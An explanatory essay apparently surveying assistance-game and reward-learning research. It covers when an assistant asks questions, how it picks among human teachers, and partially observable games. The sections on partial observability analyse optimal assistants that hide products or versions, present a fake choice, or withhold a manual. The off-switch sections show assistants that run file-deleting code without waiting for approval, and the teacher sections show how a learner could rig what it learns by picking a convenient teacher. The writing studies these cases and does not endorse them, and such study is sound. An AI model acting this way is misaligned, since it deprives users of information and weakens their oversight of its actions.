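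Planning ahead can also justify questions that a robot would skip if it considered only its current task. According to *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job* (2025), earlier robots that chose their own questions could account for the burden of asking, but they handled single tasks and didn't plan for how useful an answer would be later. If a robot is helping with only one dinner, asking where the plates go may not be worth interrupting someone, but it may be well worth it over a year of dinners.

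### Keeping options open until the answer comes

Sometimes the agent can't yet ask people what they want. In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who can't be reached at the office. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. An assistance agent can plan to make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask about the filling, and finish the pie. A reward learner can't form this plan, because it involves acting before asking.

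Suppose the crust takes an hour and the filling another, Alice gets home an hour before dinner, and the right pie is worth 1 while any other result is worth 0. If the reward learner starts work at once, it has to guess the filling, so its expected reward is 1/3. If it waits to ask her, it has one hour left for two hours' work and gets 0. The assistance agent gets 1 because it makes the crust before she gets home, then asks her which filling to make.

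*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) formalises the extreme case, in which the agent learns the true reward function at some time $t$ and can find out nothing about it before then. Its best policy trades off expected reward in the meantime against the ability to pursue many different reward functions afterwards. Leaving aside any discounting of later rewards, it maximises

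$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_{i<t}R_\theta(s_i)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[V^*_\theta(s_t)\big],$$

where $\theta$ is the unknown parameter of the reward function, $s_i$ is the state at time $i$, and $V^*_\theta(s_t)$ is the most the agent can still get from its position at time $t$ if $\theta$ is the truth. With a plain crust on the counter when Alice walks in, this last quantity is 1 for each of the three pies. With a finished apple pie, it is 1 for apple and 0 for the others, an average of 1/3. The second term rewards the robot for not committing itself, though it could also make a robot reluctant to throw anything away.

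The agent doesn't have to ask its questions in words. Shah describes a robot that is clearing dirty dishes while its owner gathers the ingredients for a pie. The robot sees what he is doing and fetches the mixing bowl. A reward learner could watch him bake one pie and help with the next, but it couldn't learn and help during the same one.

The paper also shows that solving an assistance problem is equivalent to reward learning when the problem has two phases, with all the communication in the first and all other actions in the second. Shah adds that the comparison concerns what the finished system does. Training on human feedback can produce either kind of system.

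### From 36 states to a house in Minecraft

These arguments describe agents that plan perfectly. Shah says the paper presents some mathematics and then discusses agents that are "optimal for that math", without addressing how to build them. An agent that plans badly may fail to ask a helpful question even if it has no motive to avoid the answer.

Trained agents can learn to gather information in small-scale tasks. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained pairs of agents to collect one of two kinds of object on a five-by-five grid. Only one agent in each pair, the principal, knew which kind. In one version, every move by the principal carried a penalty of 0.4, so the pair could score higher by having the assistant do the moving. The pair scored 3.6 on average, compared with 1.2 for the principal alone and 4.0 with an assistant that knew the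 target from the start. When the assistant's network had no memory, the pair scored only 2.0. Memory takes the place of an explicit belief state, since the assistant has to remember what the principal did to infer which kind to collect. In other versions of the task, the agents learned to ask explicit questions.

Realistic goals are much harder to plan for. In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), an assistant helps build houses in a version of Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. Shah and colleagues had shown that finding the best assistant for a fixed human policy amounts to solving a POMDP, so in principle the method is the same as on the child's grid. But this game has more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, while earlier assistance games had around ten possible reward parameters or fewer, so nobody can list the belief states.

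PPO, a standard learning algorithm, failed at this house-building task. It had to learn to predict the goal and act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy reward. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed or broke were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even the best-tuned version built only about 7% of the house. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict rewards and the human's actions, then uses those predictions to plan by searching over possible moves. Its assistant built 27% of the house and cut the simulated human's actions from 200 to 158. In a separate study with real players, it also reduced the number of actions they needed.

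The assistant shows some of the behaviour that Shah's argument predicts. It can dig out a foundation while it knows very little about the house, much as the robot can make a crust before it knows the filling. In one episode it built the walls too high, saw the player break one of the extra blocks, and removed the rest itself. But the game has no action for asking a question, so the assistant learns only by watching. As in other assistance games with a fixed goal, it could gain nothing by steering the player towards an easier house. The experiment tests whether planning under a hidden reward is feasible at scale, but doesn't test the failures of the standard agent on the grid.

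Other large-scale results apply when the reward is less hidden. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant and a human who play the same game over many rounds, with preferences that may change between rounds. The assistant never sees the preferences, but it sees the reward after each round, so it can learn which actions please the human. The child on the grid doesn't see its reward, and until a parent speaks, nothing it observes shows which of the two reward functions applies.

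## Choosing whom to ask

When several people could answer its question, an agent has to choose whom to ask as well as when. Their answers may differ because they want different things, or because they want the same thing and some of them make more mistakes. The agent cannot tell which from the answers alone. If they want the same thing, the agent only has to choose people who can give it good information efficiently, but if they want different things, somebody must decide whose wishes count before any answer can be right or wrong.

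### How often the father has to agree

The father is nearer on the child's grid, but Armstrong and colleagues take the mother's answer as correct. They cover the cases where the parents answer independently and where they always agree. The figures below for the cases in between and for the averaging rule come from simple arithmetic on the paper's payoffs and do not appear in it.

Let each parent be equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", and let the father agree with the mother with probability $q$. Asking him and fetching the matching object takes three turns, which subtracts 0.3. If the mother would have said the same, the object is worth 10 or 1, an average of 5.5. If she would have said the opposite, it is worth nothing. The agent's main options are therefore:

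- ask the father and act on his answer, for $5.5q - 0.3$;
- ask the mother and act on her answer, for $5.5 - 0.5 = 5.0$;
- ask nobody and take the money, for $5 - 0.1 = 4.9$.

The father is worth asking only if $5.5q - 0.3 > 5.0$, so $q$ must exceed about 0.964. He has to be this accurate because the shorter walk saves only 0.2, while a wrong answer loses 5.5 on average. The agent could also ask him first and check with the mother only if he says "doctor". That plan is worth $4.5 + 0.5q$, which is at most 5.0.

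An influenceable learner that accepts the first answer it hears values asking the father at 5.2 for every $q$. Its learning process is unriggable for every $q$, since each parent is equally likely to name either career, but it is uninfluenceable only if $q = 1$. If $q$ is 0.9, the agent goes to its father expecting 5.2 but gets a true value of 4.65, while asking its mother would have given it 5.0. A counterfactual learner that knows $q$ treats the father's answer as evidence of what the mother would say, so in this case it goes to the mother.

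### When both parents count

The designer made the mother the authority by choosing the default policy. A designer who doesn't want to favour either parent could count both parents' answers. Suppose again that the answers are independent, and that when they differ the correct reward function is the average, $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$. This rule gives each environment one reward function, so an uninfluenceable learner can follow it.

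Under the average, the money is worth 5 and the stethoscope 0.5. The stethoscope is therefore the better choice only if both parents say "doctor", which happens a quarter of the time. The child's options now have these values:

| Plan | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 |
| Ask the father, and the mother only if he says "doctor" | 4.75 |
| Ask only the father | 4.7 |
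| Ask the mother, and the father only if she says "doctor" | 4.65 |
| Ask only the mother | 4.5 |

Knowing both parents' answers would raise the reward by 1 in a quarter of cases, or by 0.25 on average. The quickest way to find out whether both would say "doctor" lowers the reward by 0.4 on average. The child therefore asks nobody and becomes a banker, even if both parents would have said "doctor".

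It does this because the banker reward is ten times larger. If the stethoscope were also worth 10 under $R_D$, asking the father and acting on his answer would be worth 7.2, compared with 4.9 for going straight to the money. But the parents only named a career, and the designer chose the values 10 and 1. Multiplying $R_D$ by ten would not change a future doctor's preferences, but it would change what the child does for the family. Preventing manipulation therefore does not settle whose values count or on what scale to compare them.

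Designers of real systems face the same choice. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics of learning from people's comparisons, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) ask what a system should estimate when its annotators disagree. It could estimate an average reward function, one for each subgroup, one for each person, or a combination designed to be robust.

Some methods keep people's values separate. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), Rachel Freedman describes a technique that learns a small set of shared reward functions and represents each person by their weights on that set. Once the set is fixed, a few comparisons are enough to estimate a new person's weights. On the grid, the shared functions could be $R_B$ and $R_D$. If the mother favours banking and the father medicine, her weights would be 1 and 0, and his 0 and 1. This records their disagreement accurately,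 but a child who can have only one career still needs a rule for combining their preferences.

### Teachers with the same values

Once the designer has declared the mother's word correct, the father's disagreements with her count as mistakes, so he is a less reliable teacher, though quicker to ask. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) model this kind of situation as a Hidden Utility Bandit. (In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler choosing among slot machines.) They assume that all teachers share one utility function, and leave the problem of combining different values to social choice theory, the study of how groups can make decisions from individual preferences.

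A Hidden Utility Bandit consists of:

- a set of items, each with a utility $\mathcal{U}(i)$ that the agent can't see;
- a set of arms, each of which produces items with fixed probabilities that the agent also can't see;
- a set of teachers, each with a known reliability $\beta$ and a known fee;
- a rule for picking the two items that a teacher compares, which is random in the experiments;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less.

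On each step the agent either pulls an arm or asks a teacher. If it pulls an arm, it sees which item comes out and receives that item's utility, but doesn't see how much that is. If it asks a teacher, it sees two items and learns which one the teacher prefers, but it incurs the fee and receives no utility on that step. It aims to maximise its expected discounted total of utility minus fees.

Teachers are Boltzmann-rational, so a teacher with reliability $\beta$ picks the better of two items with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in utility between them. A teacher with $\beta = 0$ picks at random, and one with a very large $\beta$ almost always picks the better item.

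In the running example, a system recommends conferences to a PhD student. The items are three types of paper. Application papers are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. The arms are three machine learning conferences, each with a different mix of papers.

| Conference | Application | Benchmark | Theory | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 6.6 |
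| ICML | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5.6 |
| AAAI | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.2 |

The system can ask any of three professors, whose reliabilities are 0, 0.01 and 50. They charge nothing, so asking one only uses up a day the system could have spent recommending a conference.

The ranking of the three types isn't enough to pick a conference. If application papers were worth 6 instead of 8, the ranking would be the same, but ICLR would be worth 5.0 and ICML 5.2. The system therefore needs to learn how much better application papers are than benchmark papers.

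### What mistakes reveal

A professor who never makes a mistake can't supply this information, because they prefer application papers every time, whether the gap is 1 or 3. A professor with $\beta = 1$ sometimes picks the benchmark paper, and does so less often when the gap is larger. Over a hundred comparisons, they would pick it about 27 times if the gap were 1 and about 5 times if the gap were 3. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) uses this effect to choose teachers.

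Fisher information, a standard statistical measure, shows how much an answer reveals about the size of the gap. If the teacher picks the better item with probability $p$, the information in one answer is

$$I = \beta^2\,p\,(1-p),$$

and $n$ answers determine the gap to within a standard error of roughly $1/\sqrt{nI}$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the answer is almost certain. The factor $\beta^2$ is close to zero when the teacher is almost guessing.

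| Reliability $\beta$ | Correct if gap is 1 | Correct if gap is 3 | Information if gap is 1 | Information if gap is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 50.75% | 0.000025 | 0.000025 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 95.3% | 0.20 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 99.99% | 0.41 | 0.001 |
| 50 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The best teacher for measuring the gap in value between two options picks the better one about 92% of the time. This means a reliability of about 2.4 for a gap of 1 and about 0.8 for a gap of 3.

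But when the agent doesn't yet know which item is ahead by 1, one answer from the professor with $\beta = 50$ is enough to identify it, while an answer from the professor with $\beta = 1$ is wrong 27% of the time. Barnett and colleagues found that the most reliable teacher is the most informative when the agent's beliefs are very broad or favour neither item. Once the agent is fairly sure of the order, a less reliable teacher, in some cases one with $\beta$ near 1, becomes more informative.

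The algorithm looks one question ahead. For each teacher, it calculates how far the agent's beliefs would be from the truth, on average, after that teacher's answer, then asks the teacher with the smallest expected error. If the questions are random and every teacher's reliability is positive and finite, the agent's beliefs provably converge to the true reward function. The proof doesn't cover a teacher who only guesses or one who never errs.

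An experiment tested the algorithm on simulated restaurant recommendations. The reward depended on how clean a restaurant was, how spicy its food was and whether it catered for vegans. There were 21 teachers, with reliabilities $\beta$ spread evenly from 0 to 4. In each of 100 repetitions with different true rewards, the agent asked 100 questions. Choosing teachers by expected error gave more accurate beliefs than always asking the most reliable teacher, asking one at random, or always asking the one with $\beta = 1$. The algorithm tended to start with reliable teachers, whose answers showed which features counted for or against a restaurant, and then move to less reliable ones, whose answers showed by how much.

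These simulated teachers made mistakes in exactly the way the algorithm assumes. Real people's mistakes may not depend on the size of the gap. If an inattentive annotator picks the wrong item 27% of the time, however obvious the answer, an agent that rates this annotator at $\beta = 1$ will conclude that every gap is about 1. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out systematic biases in human judgement. This finding depends on the model more than most findings do, because the agent gets its information from the pattern of errors.

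### Planning when to ask and whom

Barnett and colleagues' algorithm only gathers information. It doesn't penalize asking questions or act on the answers. Freedman and colleagues' method, Active Teacher Selection, decides at each step whether to pull an arm or ask a teacher, and which arm or teacher to choose.

It treats the Hidden Utility Bandit as a POMDP, like the child's problem on the grid. The hidden state consists of the utilities and the arms' probabilities, which never change. To choose its next step, the agent simulates many possible futures from its current belief state, building a tree of actions and observations. At the edge of the tree, it estimates the remaining reward by assuming it will keep pulling whichever arm looks best at that point. With enough simulations per step, its choices converge to the best ones, but Freedman and colleagues have no bound on how far it falls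 short with a limited number.

They tested it on 20 versions of the conference problem with different utilities and mixes of papers, running each method 25 times for 1,000 steps on each version. One baseline picked any action at random, and another recommended conferences at random without asking anyone. A third, the naive method, explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps, estimated the utilities from one professor's answers, and then recommended the conference that looked best. It represents common practice in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train language models on people's comparisons, in which developers typically collect a batch of comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and then train the system on that model.

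Active Teacher Selection earned the most discounted reward and learned the most accurate utilities. Both it and the naive methods recommended the best conference about twice as often as the baseline that recommended at random. With 100 or 200 steps of exploration, the naive method found the best conference about as often as Active Teacher Selection but earned less because it spent more time exploring. When Freedman and colleagues added fees for the professors and then raised them, Active Teacher Selection asked fewer questions, took longer to find the best conference, and earned slightly less.

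The agent earned consistently more when it could choose its teacher than when it was assigned one at random, which is closer to how RLHF works. With random teachers, it could still decide when to ask, but it typically failed to identify the best conference and recommended all three about equally often. This fits the professors' reliabilities, since two of the three are practically guessing and an answer from a randomly assigned professor is right only about two times in three.

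The experiment is good evidence that an agent gains by avoiding bad teachers, but weaker evidence that it can gain from a teacher's mistakes. Freedman and colleagues say it is sometimes more informative to ask the professor with $\beta = 0.01$ than the one with $\beta = 50$, and this is true for measuring a gap of 1. But the table shows that either professor reveals very little. Even a thousand answers from the less reliable one would leave a standard error of about 6 on a gap of 1 or 3.

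The naive method is a weak baseline because it estimated utilities from this same professor. It is also hard to see how it found the best conference so often from this professor's answers. It could not have switched to the best professor, because it estimates each gap between utilities from how often the professor errs.

### Testing vaccines

Freedman and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated COVID-19 vaccine trial, in which the teachers are medical tests. The items are a patient's symptoms, with utilities of 8 for no symptoms, 3 for a cough and 0.5 for a fever. The arms are two vaccines and no vaccine, with expected utilities of 7.5, 5.75 and 5.0. The three tests differ in reliability and price.

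| Test | Estimated price | Fee in the model | Reliability $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom survey | $1.20 | 0.006 | 0.36 |
| Antigen test | $42 | 0.21 | 1.32 |
| RT-PCR test | $62 | 0.31 | 2.54 |

The reliabilities came from published data on how often each test detects an infection. Each method again ran 25 times for 1,000 steps. Active Teacher Selection identified the better vaccine with few tests, while the naive methods needed far more. The baseline that picked arms at random and never ran a test could not identify the better vaccine, yet it earned slightly more reward than Active Teacher Selection.

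Freedman and colleagues suggest that this baseline did well because it avoided high testing costs. In their model, though, a test adds at most 0.31 in fees, while the step it uses would have earned 5 even on the worst arm. A perfect planner would never expect to earn less than the baseline, since it could also pick arms at random. The shortfall must therefore come from approximate planning, or from this one trial being unfavourable compared with the cases the agent thought possible.

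The result also shows a gap between the trial's purpose and its reward. The researchers wanted to know which vaccine was best, but the agent is rewarded for that knowledge only if it leads to better choices during the trial. If the knowledge matters to people outside the trial, the designer has to include its value to them in the reward.

### Whether the agent can pick a convenient teacher

An agent in a Hidden Utility Bandit chooses its own teachers, but unlike the child that chooses its career by choosing a parent, it can't use this choice to decide which values it learns, provided that its model of the teachers is correct. The agent is a direct learner, so its learning process is uninfluenceable, and it picks a teacher only for how much the answer will reveal and how much the query will cost.

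This guarantee is relative to a prior, and the agent's prior includes its opinion of each teacher. Suppose an agent believes that a teacher is right 95% of the time about which of two careers is better, but the teacher recommends banking to everyone. Before asking, the agent gives each career an even chance of being better. After asking, it is always 95% sure that banking is better. Under the prior of someone who knows that the teacher always says this, the agent's choice of whom to ask changes its expected reward function, so the process is riggable.

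The agent has no motive to exploit this as long as it uses the same model to predict an answer and to interpret it, because it expects the teacher to say "doctor" half the time. But designers might separate the two tasks by fixing each teacher's reliability in the rule that updates the reward, and training the policy by trial and error to score well on the resulting reward function. The policy could then learn that asking this teacher leads to banking and a high score. The agent would seek him out for the same reason that the child visits its mother when it knows what she will say. Active Teacher Selection avoids this problem because its planner simulates answers from the same model that it uses to update its beliefs.

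### Misjudging reliability

Suppose application papers are really worth 6, so that ICML is the better conference. Benchmark papers are worth 5, so a professor with $\beta = 3$ prefers application papers about 95% of the time. If the system assumes that $\beta = 1$, it will infer a gap of 3 from this rate, value application papers at 8, and recommend ICLR.

An agent that overrates a teacher can also become confident without learning anything. Suppose it knows that one of two items is better by 1, and it treats a teacher who only guesses as having $\beta = 3$. Each answer multiplies the odds in favor of the chosen item by $e^3$, or about 20. Three guesses agree a quarter of the time, and the agent is then more than 99.9% sure which item is better. Letting the agent choose its teachers can make this worse, since an agent that looks for informative teachers is likely to return to one it overrates.

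Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate reliability instead of assuming it. If a teacher picks the better of two items with probability $p$, then

$$\beta\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose one teacher picks the better item 73% of the time and another picks it 95% of the time. The products of reliability and the utility difference $\Delta$ are then 1 and 3. Both teachers compared the same items and share the same utilities, so $\Delta$ is the same for both, and the second teacher is three times as reliable. We can't recover $\Delta$ from the answers, so we learn only the ratio of the reliabilities.

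In a simulation with true reliabilities of 0.01 and 1, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061, which Freedman and colleagues call accurate. This means a typical error of about 0.25, which is small compared with 1 but large compared with 0.01, so the method could rate a teacher who is almost guessing as moderately useful.

### Mistakes and different values

The formula can compare two teachers only if they have the same values. If their values may differ, the teacher who picks an item 95% of the time might be three times as reliable as the other, or might care three times as much. As in the child's problem of scale, comparisons alone can't show whether a parent who wavers is careless or has only a mild preference.

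Work from 2025 and 2026 estimates reliability from much larger sets of real answers. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) learn one shared reward function and each annotator's reliability, which depends on traits such as age, education and familiarity with language models. They drew 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from language models. They estimated that reliability was 0.283 higher than in a baseline group for people aged 55 to 64, 0.203 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models, and 0.079 lower for people unsure whether they had used one directly. Fluent English made a difference of only 0.009.

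In this model, a person is "reliable" if their choices follow the shared reward function, so people who consistently want something different look unreliable. Reliability can be negative, in which case the model treats a person's preference for an answer as evidence that the answer is worse.

Suppose, as an extreme example, that younger annotators prefer short answers 73% of the time and older annotators prefer long answers 73% of the time. The model can fit this perfectly by making short answers better by 1, with a reliability of 1 for the young and −1 for the old. It can fit the data equally well by making long answers better by 1 and swapping the reliabilities. To rule out such ambiguity, Liu, Lu and Sun hold part of the reliability formula fixed. If the fixed part gives one group a reliability of 1, the other group's preferences count as wrong, however many people are in each group. The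 PRISM estimates are nowhere near this extreme, but they can't show how much of a group's lower score comes from carelessness and how much from different tastes.

Other recent methods make narrower assumptions about annotators. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes how to choose informative questions for a single annotator and leaves multiple annotators to future work. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a method that chooses the question and the annotator together, since someone may judge computer code well and medical advice poorly. Many earlier methods give each person a single reliability rating for all subjects. But separate ratings for each subject have the same ambiguity, because a doctor who disagrees with everyone else about medical advice may be the only one who is right.

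An agent that chooses its teachers can turn such a misreading into a lasting bias. Freedman and colleagues warn in the 2026 version of their paper that reliability estimates may correlate with seniority, education or cultural background. If the estimates are biased, the agent may ask some groups less often and leave out their views. It would then collect fewer of the answers that could correct its estimates of their reliability. Freedman and colleagues suggest auditing the estimates and setting fairness constraints on how the agent distributes its questions. An audit can show that the agent rarely asks a group, but deciding whether that group is mistaken or wants something different requires evidence beyond the comparisons.

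## When the human sees only part of the world

Even a reliable teacher can give a bad answer about something they haven't seen. A user who judges a software installation by its log may approve a failed one because the log is empty. The agent may know what went wrong, and it can often affect what appears in the log. Emmons and colleagues find that even an assistant with exactly the same goals as the user would sometimes hide information from her.

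### A game in which both players have blind spots

In a partially observable assistance game, the human and the assistant might not see the full state of the world. After each turn, each player gets a private observation that can depend on the new state and on the actions both players just took. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected total reward.

An assistant in this game often has good reason to be open with the human. In one example, it installs CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics processors, on a machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment averages −0.5, so she doesn't run it and they get 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only after a success,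 and they average 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, which lets her see when the installation has failed.

Emmons and colleagues define hiding by comparing how informative signals are. Signal A is less informative than signal B if someone could produce A from B by deleting or scrambling parts of B, without looking at the state, but could not produce B from A in the same way. An action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the reward but given her a more informative signal. The definition excludes cases where the assistant must give up something else to keep her informed.

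If the human's observations reveal everything the assistant sees, some optimal pair of policies never uses an interfering action. But if the assistant has private information, it may need to use such an action to behave optimally.

### Hiding options to pass on what the assistant knows

Suppose the human asks for a list of the available CUDA versions, out of ten that exist. Only some of the available versions are compatible with her other software, and only the assistant can see which. It can remove any versions from the list before she reads it, and she then installs one from what remains. Installing a compatible version is worth 1. If four versions are available and one is compatible, she picks the compatible one a quarter of the time from the full list, and every time if the assistant removes the other three.

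The assistant has 1,024 possible actions here, and all but one hide a version, or would if that version were available. Every optimal pair of policies uses interfering actions, even though the human simply takes the list at face value.

Each deletion on its own removes information. But a human who knows that the assistant deletes exactly the incompatible versions can learn from the short list which versions are compatible, which they could not have learned from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition of interference, which compares whole policies and lets the human take the assistant's policy into account. By this definition, filtering the list is not interference. They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant does not interfere in this sense.

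The proof extends the argument that a free question never hurts an uninfluenceable learner. It starts with an optimal pair in which the assistant's policy interferes, and replaces that policy with a more informative one that has the same effects on the world. The human can scramble the extra information herself and act as she did before, so the new pair is still optimal. A still more informative policy might always exist, so the proof uses an optimal one that leaves the least uncertainty about the state.

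A human who knows the assistant's policy can form accurate probabilities about the world even when the assistant interferes, though she will be less certain. This is why Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception". A user who doesn't know the list has been filtered lacks this protection.

If the assistant can send the human unlimited messages without penalty, at least one optimal pair of policies avoids interfering actions, because the assistant can tell the human which versions are compatible. In practice, messages take time to read and people misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to persist even for assistants that can send text.

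### Hiding the real choice to find out what the human wants

The assistant may also interfere because it needs information from the human. In another example, she picks one of two computers for a job. Sometimes both have ordinary processors, one from Intel and one from AMD, and she has a weak preference between the brands. She has a strong preference about whether her jobs run on ordinary or graphics processors. The assistant doesn't know either preference, and it will later have to choose between the two processor types for her.

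Suppose each of her preferences is equally likely to go either way. The right brand is worth 1 now, and the right type is worth 10 later. If the assistant shows her the real choice, she picks her favourite brand, which reveals nothing about which type she prefers. The assistant has to guess the type later, so the expected total is $1 + 5 = 6$. If it makes one of the computers look like a graphics machine, her choice reveals which type she prefers. She gets the right brand only half the time, but the expected total is $0.5 + 10 = 10.5$.

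This is interference under both definitions. It is consistent with the theorem because in another optimal pair, the assistant shows her the real choice. In that pair, she uses her pick as a code, taking the first computer if she prefers graphics processors and the second if she doesn't. Emmons and colleagues think this implausible, since she would have to ignore which of the two computers she prefers and agree on the code beforehand.

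The problem goes away if the human can state her preferences. When both players can send each other unlimited messages, some optimal pair of policies has no interference of either kind, and the human can choose whatever is best for her at each moment. In the example, she tells the assistant which type of processor she wants. Emmons and colleagues consider the objection that the assistant could always ask, and reply that asking before each of many decisions would be a burden. But the assistant in the example could learn the one standing preference it needs by asking a single question. The case for the fake menu is therefore strongest when people can't easily put what they want into words.

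### Hiding details to prevent mistakes

An assistant may have a motive to interfere even when neither player has private information. Suppose the human chooses between two settings for a command. One is worth 0, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her a manual that gives the exact values or a summary that reveals only which setting is better. After reading the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4.

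If she were perfectly rational, it wouldn't matter which she read. Suppose instead that she is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$. With the summary, the reward averages

$$4 \cdot \frac{e^4}{e^4 + 1} \approx 3.93.$$

With the manual, it averages

$$\frac12 \cdot 7 \cdot \frac{e^7}{e^7+1} + \frac12 \cdot \frac{e}{e+1} \approx 3.86.$$

The manual does worse because it lets her see which cases have little at stake, and in those cases a Boltzmann-rational person picks the worse setting 27% of the time. With the summary, she treats every case as a gap of 4 and picks the worse setting less than 2% of the time.

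The effect depends on how reliable she is. At $\beta = 0.5$, the manual is better (3.71 against 3.52). Emmons and colleagues prove that a sufficiently unreliable human always does at least as well with more information. They also suggest that people are more likely to misread a long manual, which is plausible, but the calculation doesn't include the manual's length. The result comes entirely from the assumption that people make more mistakes when the gap is small.

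### How much to hide

When the assistant hides an option, it may hide something the human knew was good. Emmons and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated game with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two scores, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The human sees the first score for every product, and the assistant sees the second score for some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the human picks from the rest, favouring those with higher first scores. The assistant does best to hide the products with the lowest second scores, counting any it can't see as 0.5.

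The two experiments simulated 30,000 games for each setting. In one, the assistant saw two scores and the human's reliability $\beta$ ranged from 0.01 to 100. In the other, the number of scores the assistant saw ranged from 0 to 5. The averages in the table were calculated by hand for two extreme cases, a human who picks at random and one who always picks the best visible score.

| Products hidden | Random human, assistant sees 2 scores | Error-free human, assistant sees 0 | Error-free human, assistant sees 2 | Error-free human, assistant sees 5 |
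|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

The simulations show the same pattern. When the human was barely better than random, the assistant did best by hiding four products and in effect choosing for her, even though it knew less than she did. As she became more reliable, hiding too many products destroyed more information than it conveyed. An assistant with no private scores did only harm by hiding products, and one with more private scores had reason to hide more.

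Hiding is also a crude way to pass on information. If the assistant could see all five of its scores and tell them to a human who makes no errors, the average would be about 1.48, compared with 1.42 for the best amount of hiding.

### When the assistant waits for permission

Unequal information also affects whether an assistant asks before acting. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, an assistant can take an action, switch itself off, or wait for the human to either approve the action or switch the assistant off. Waiting itself carries no penalty, and both players get the same payoff. If the human is rational and knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always wait without losing anything.

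In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each player see only part of the state. If the assistant's observation adds no information about the state beyond what the human's observation gives, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always waits. If instead the human's observation adds nothing to the assistant's, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant never waits. Both results can hold even when neither player sees the whole state.

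When each player knows something the other doesn't, it can be best to wait only sometimes. Suppose an assistant has code that deletes files. The human knows which operating system version she has, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
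| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human approves only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is $(-1+5)/4 = 1$. Her decisions about legacy code are wrong in both cases, since she refuses it on version 1.0, where it is worth 3, and approves it on version 2.0, where it is worth −1. In the optimal pair, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, for an average of $(3-1+5)/4 = 7/4$.

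### Why a better-informed human may get fewer questions

The assistant does not always ask more often when the human knows more. Garber and colleagues show this with a variant that has three equally likely versions and two types of code.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human sees only the first digit of the version number. She refuses on 1.0 and 1.1, where the code averages −0.75, and approves on 2.0. The assistant does best by waiting every time, which gives an average of $6/6 = 1$.

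If she can see the full number, she also approves when it is 1.1, where the code averages 0.5. This helps with type B but makes her answers about type A worse, because she now approves the version with a payoff of −2. Over the three versions, waiting for her answer on type A gives a total of $-2+3 = 1$, while running it without asking gives $1-2+3 = 2$. So the assistant stops asking about type A, and the average payoff rises to 4/3.

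Limiting what the assistant knows can have the same effect. Suppose a bug-fixing assistant works for a programmer who is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, on code that is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs. At those three levels, its fixes are worth 2, 3 and 4 to a novice, and −4, −1 and 2 to an expert. If the assistant can tell all three levels apart, it waits for permission unless there are many bugs, and the average value is 11/6. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it waits only when there are few bugs, because waiting in the other two cases would give up the expert's gain of 2 to avoid a loss of 1. The average value then falls to 5/3.

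A limited communication channel can also make the assistant defer less. In a third game, an assistant that can't send messages always waits. With two possible messages, it waits only in two situations, which Garber and colleagues can make as rare as they like. With a third message, it can describe everything it sees and can again wait in every situation.

In all these games, more information never lowers the payoff of the best pair of policies. This guarantee fails if the human draws no conclusions from the fact that the assistant asked. Suppose code is slightly bad on average for one version of her system, but the assistant would only ask about code that is good for it. If she can't tell this version from a better one, she approves the code for both. Once she can tell them apart, she refuses it for the worse version, although the request was evidence that the code was good. In Garber and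 colleagues' example, her extra knowledge lowers the average payoff from 1/2 to 1/3, so an assistant would have reason to keep it from her.

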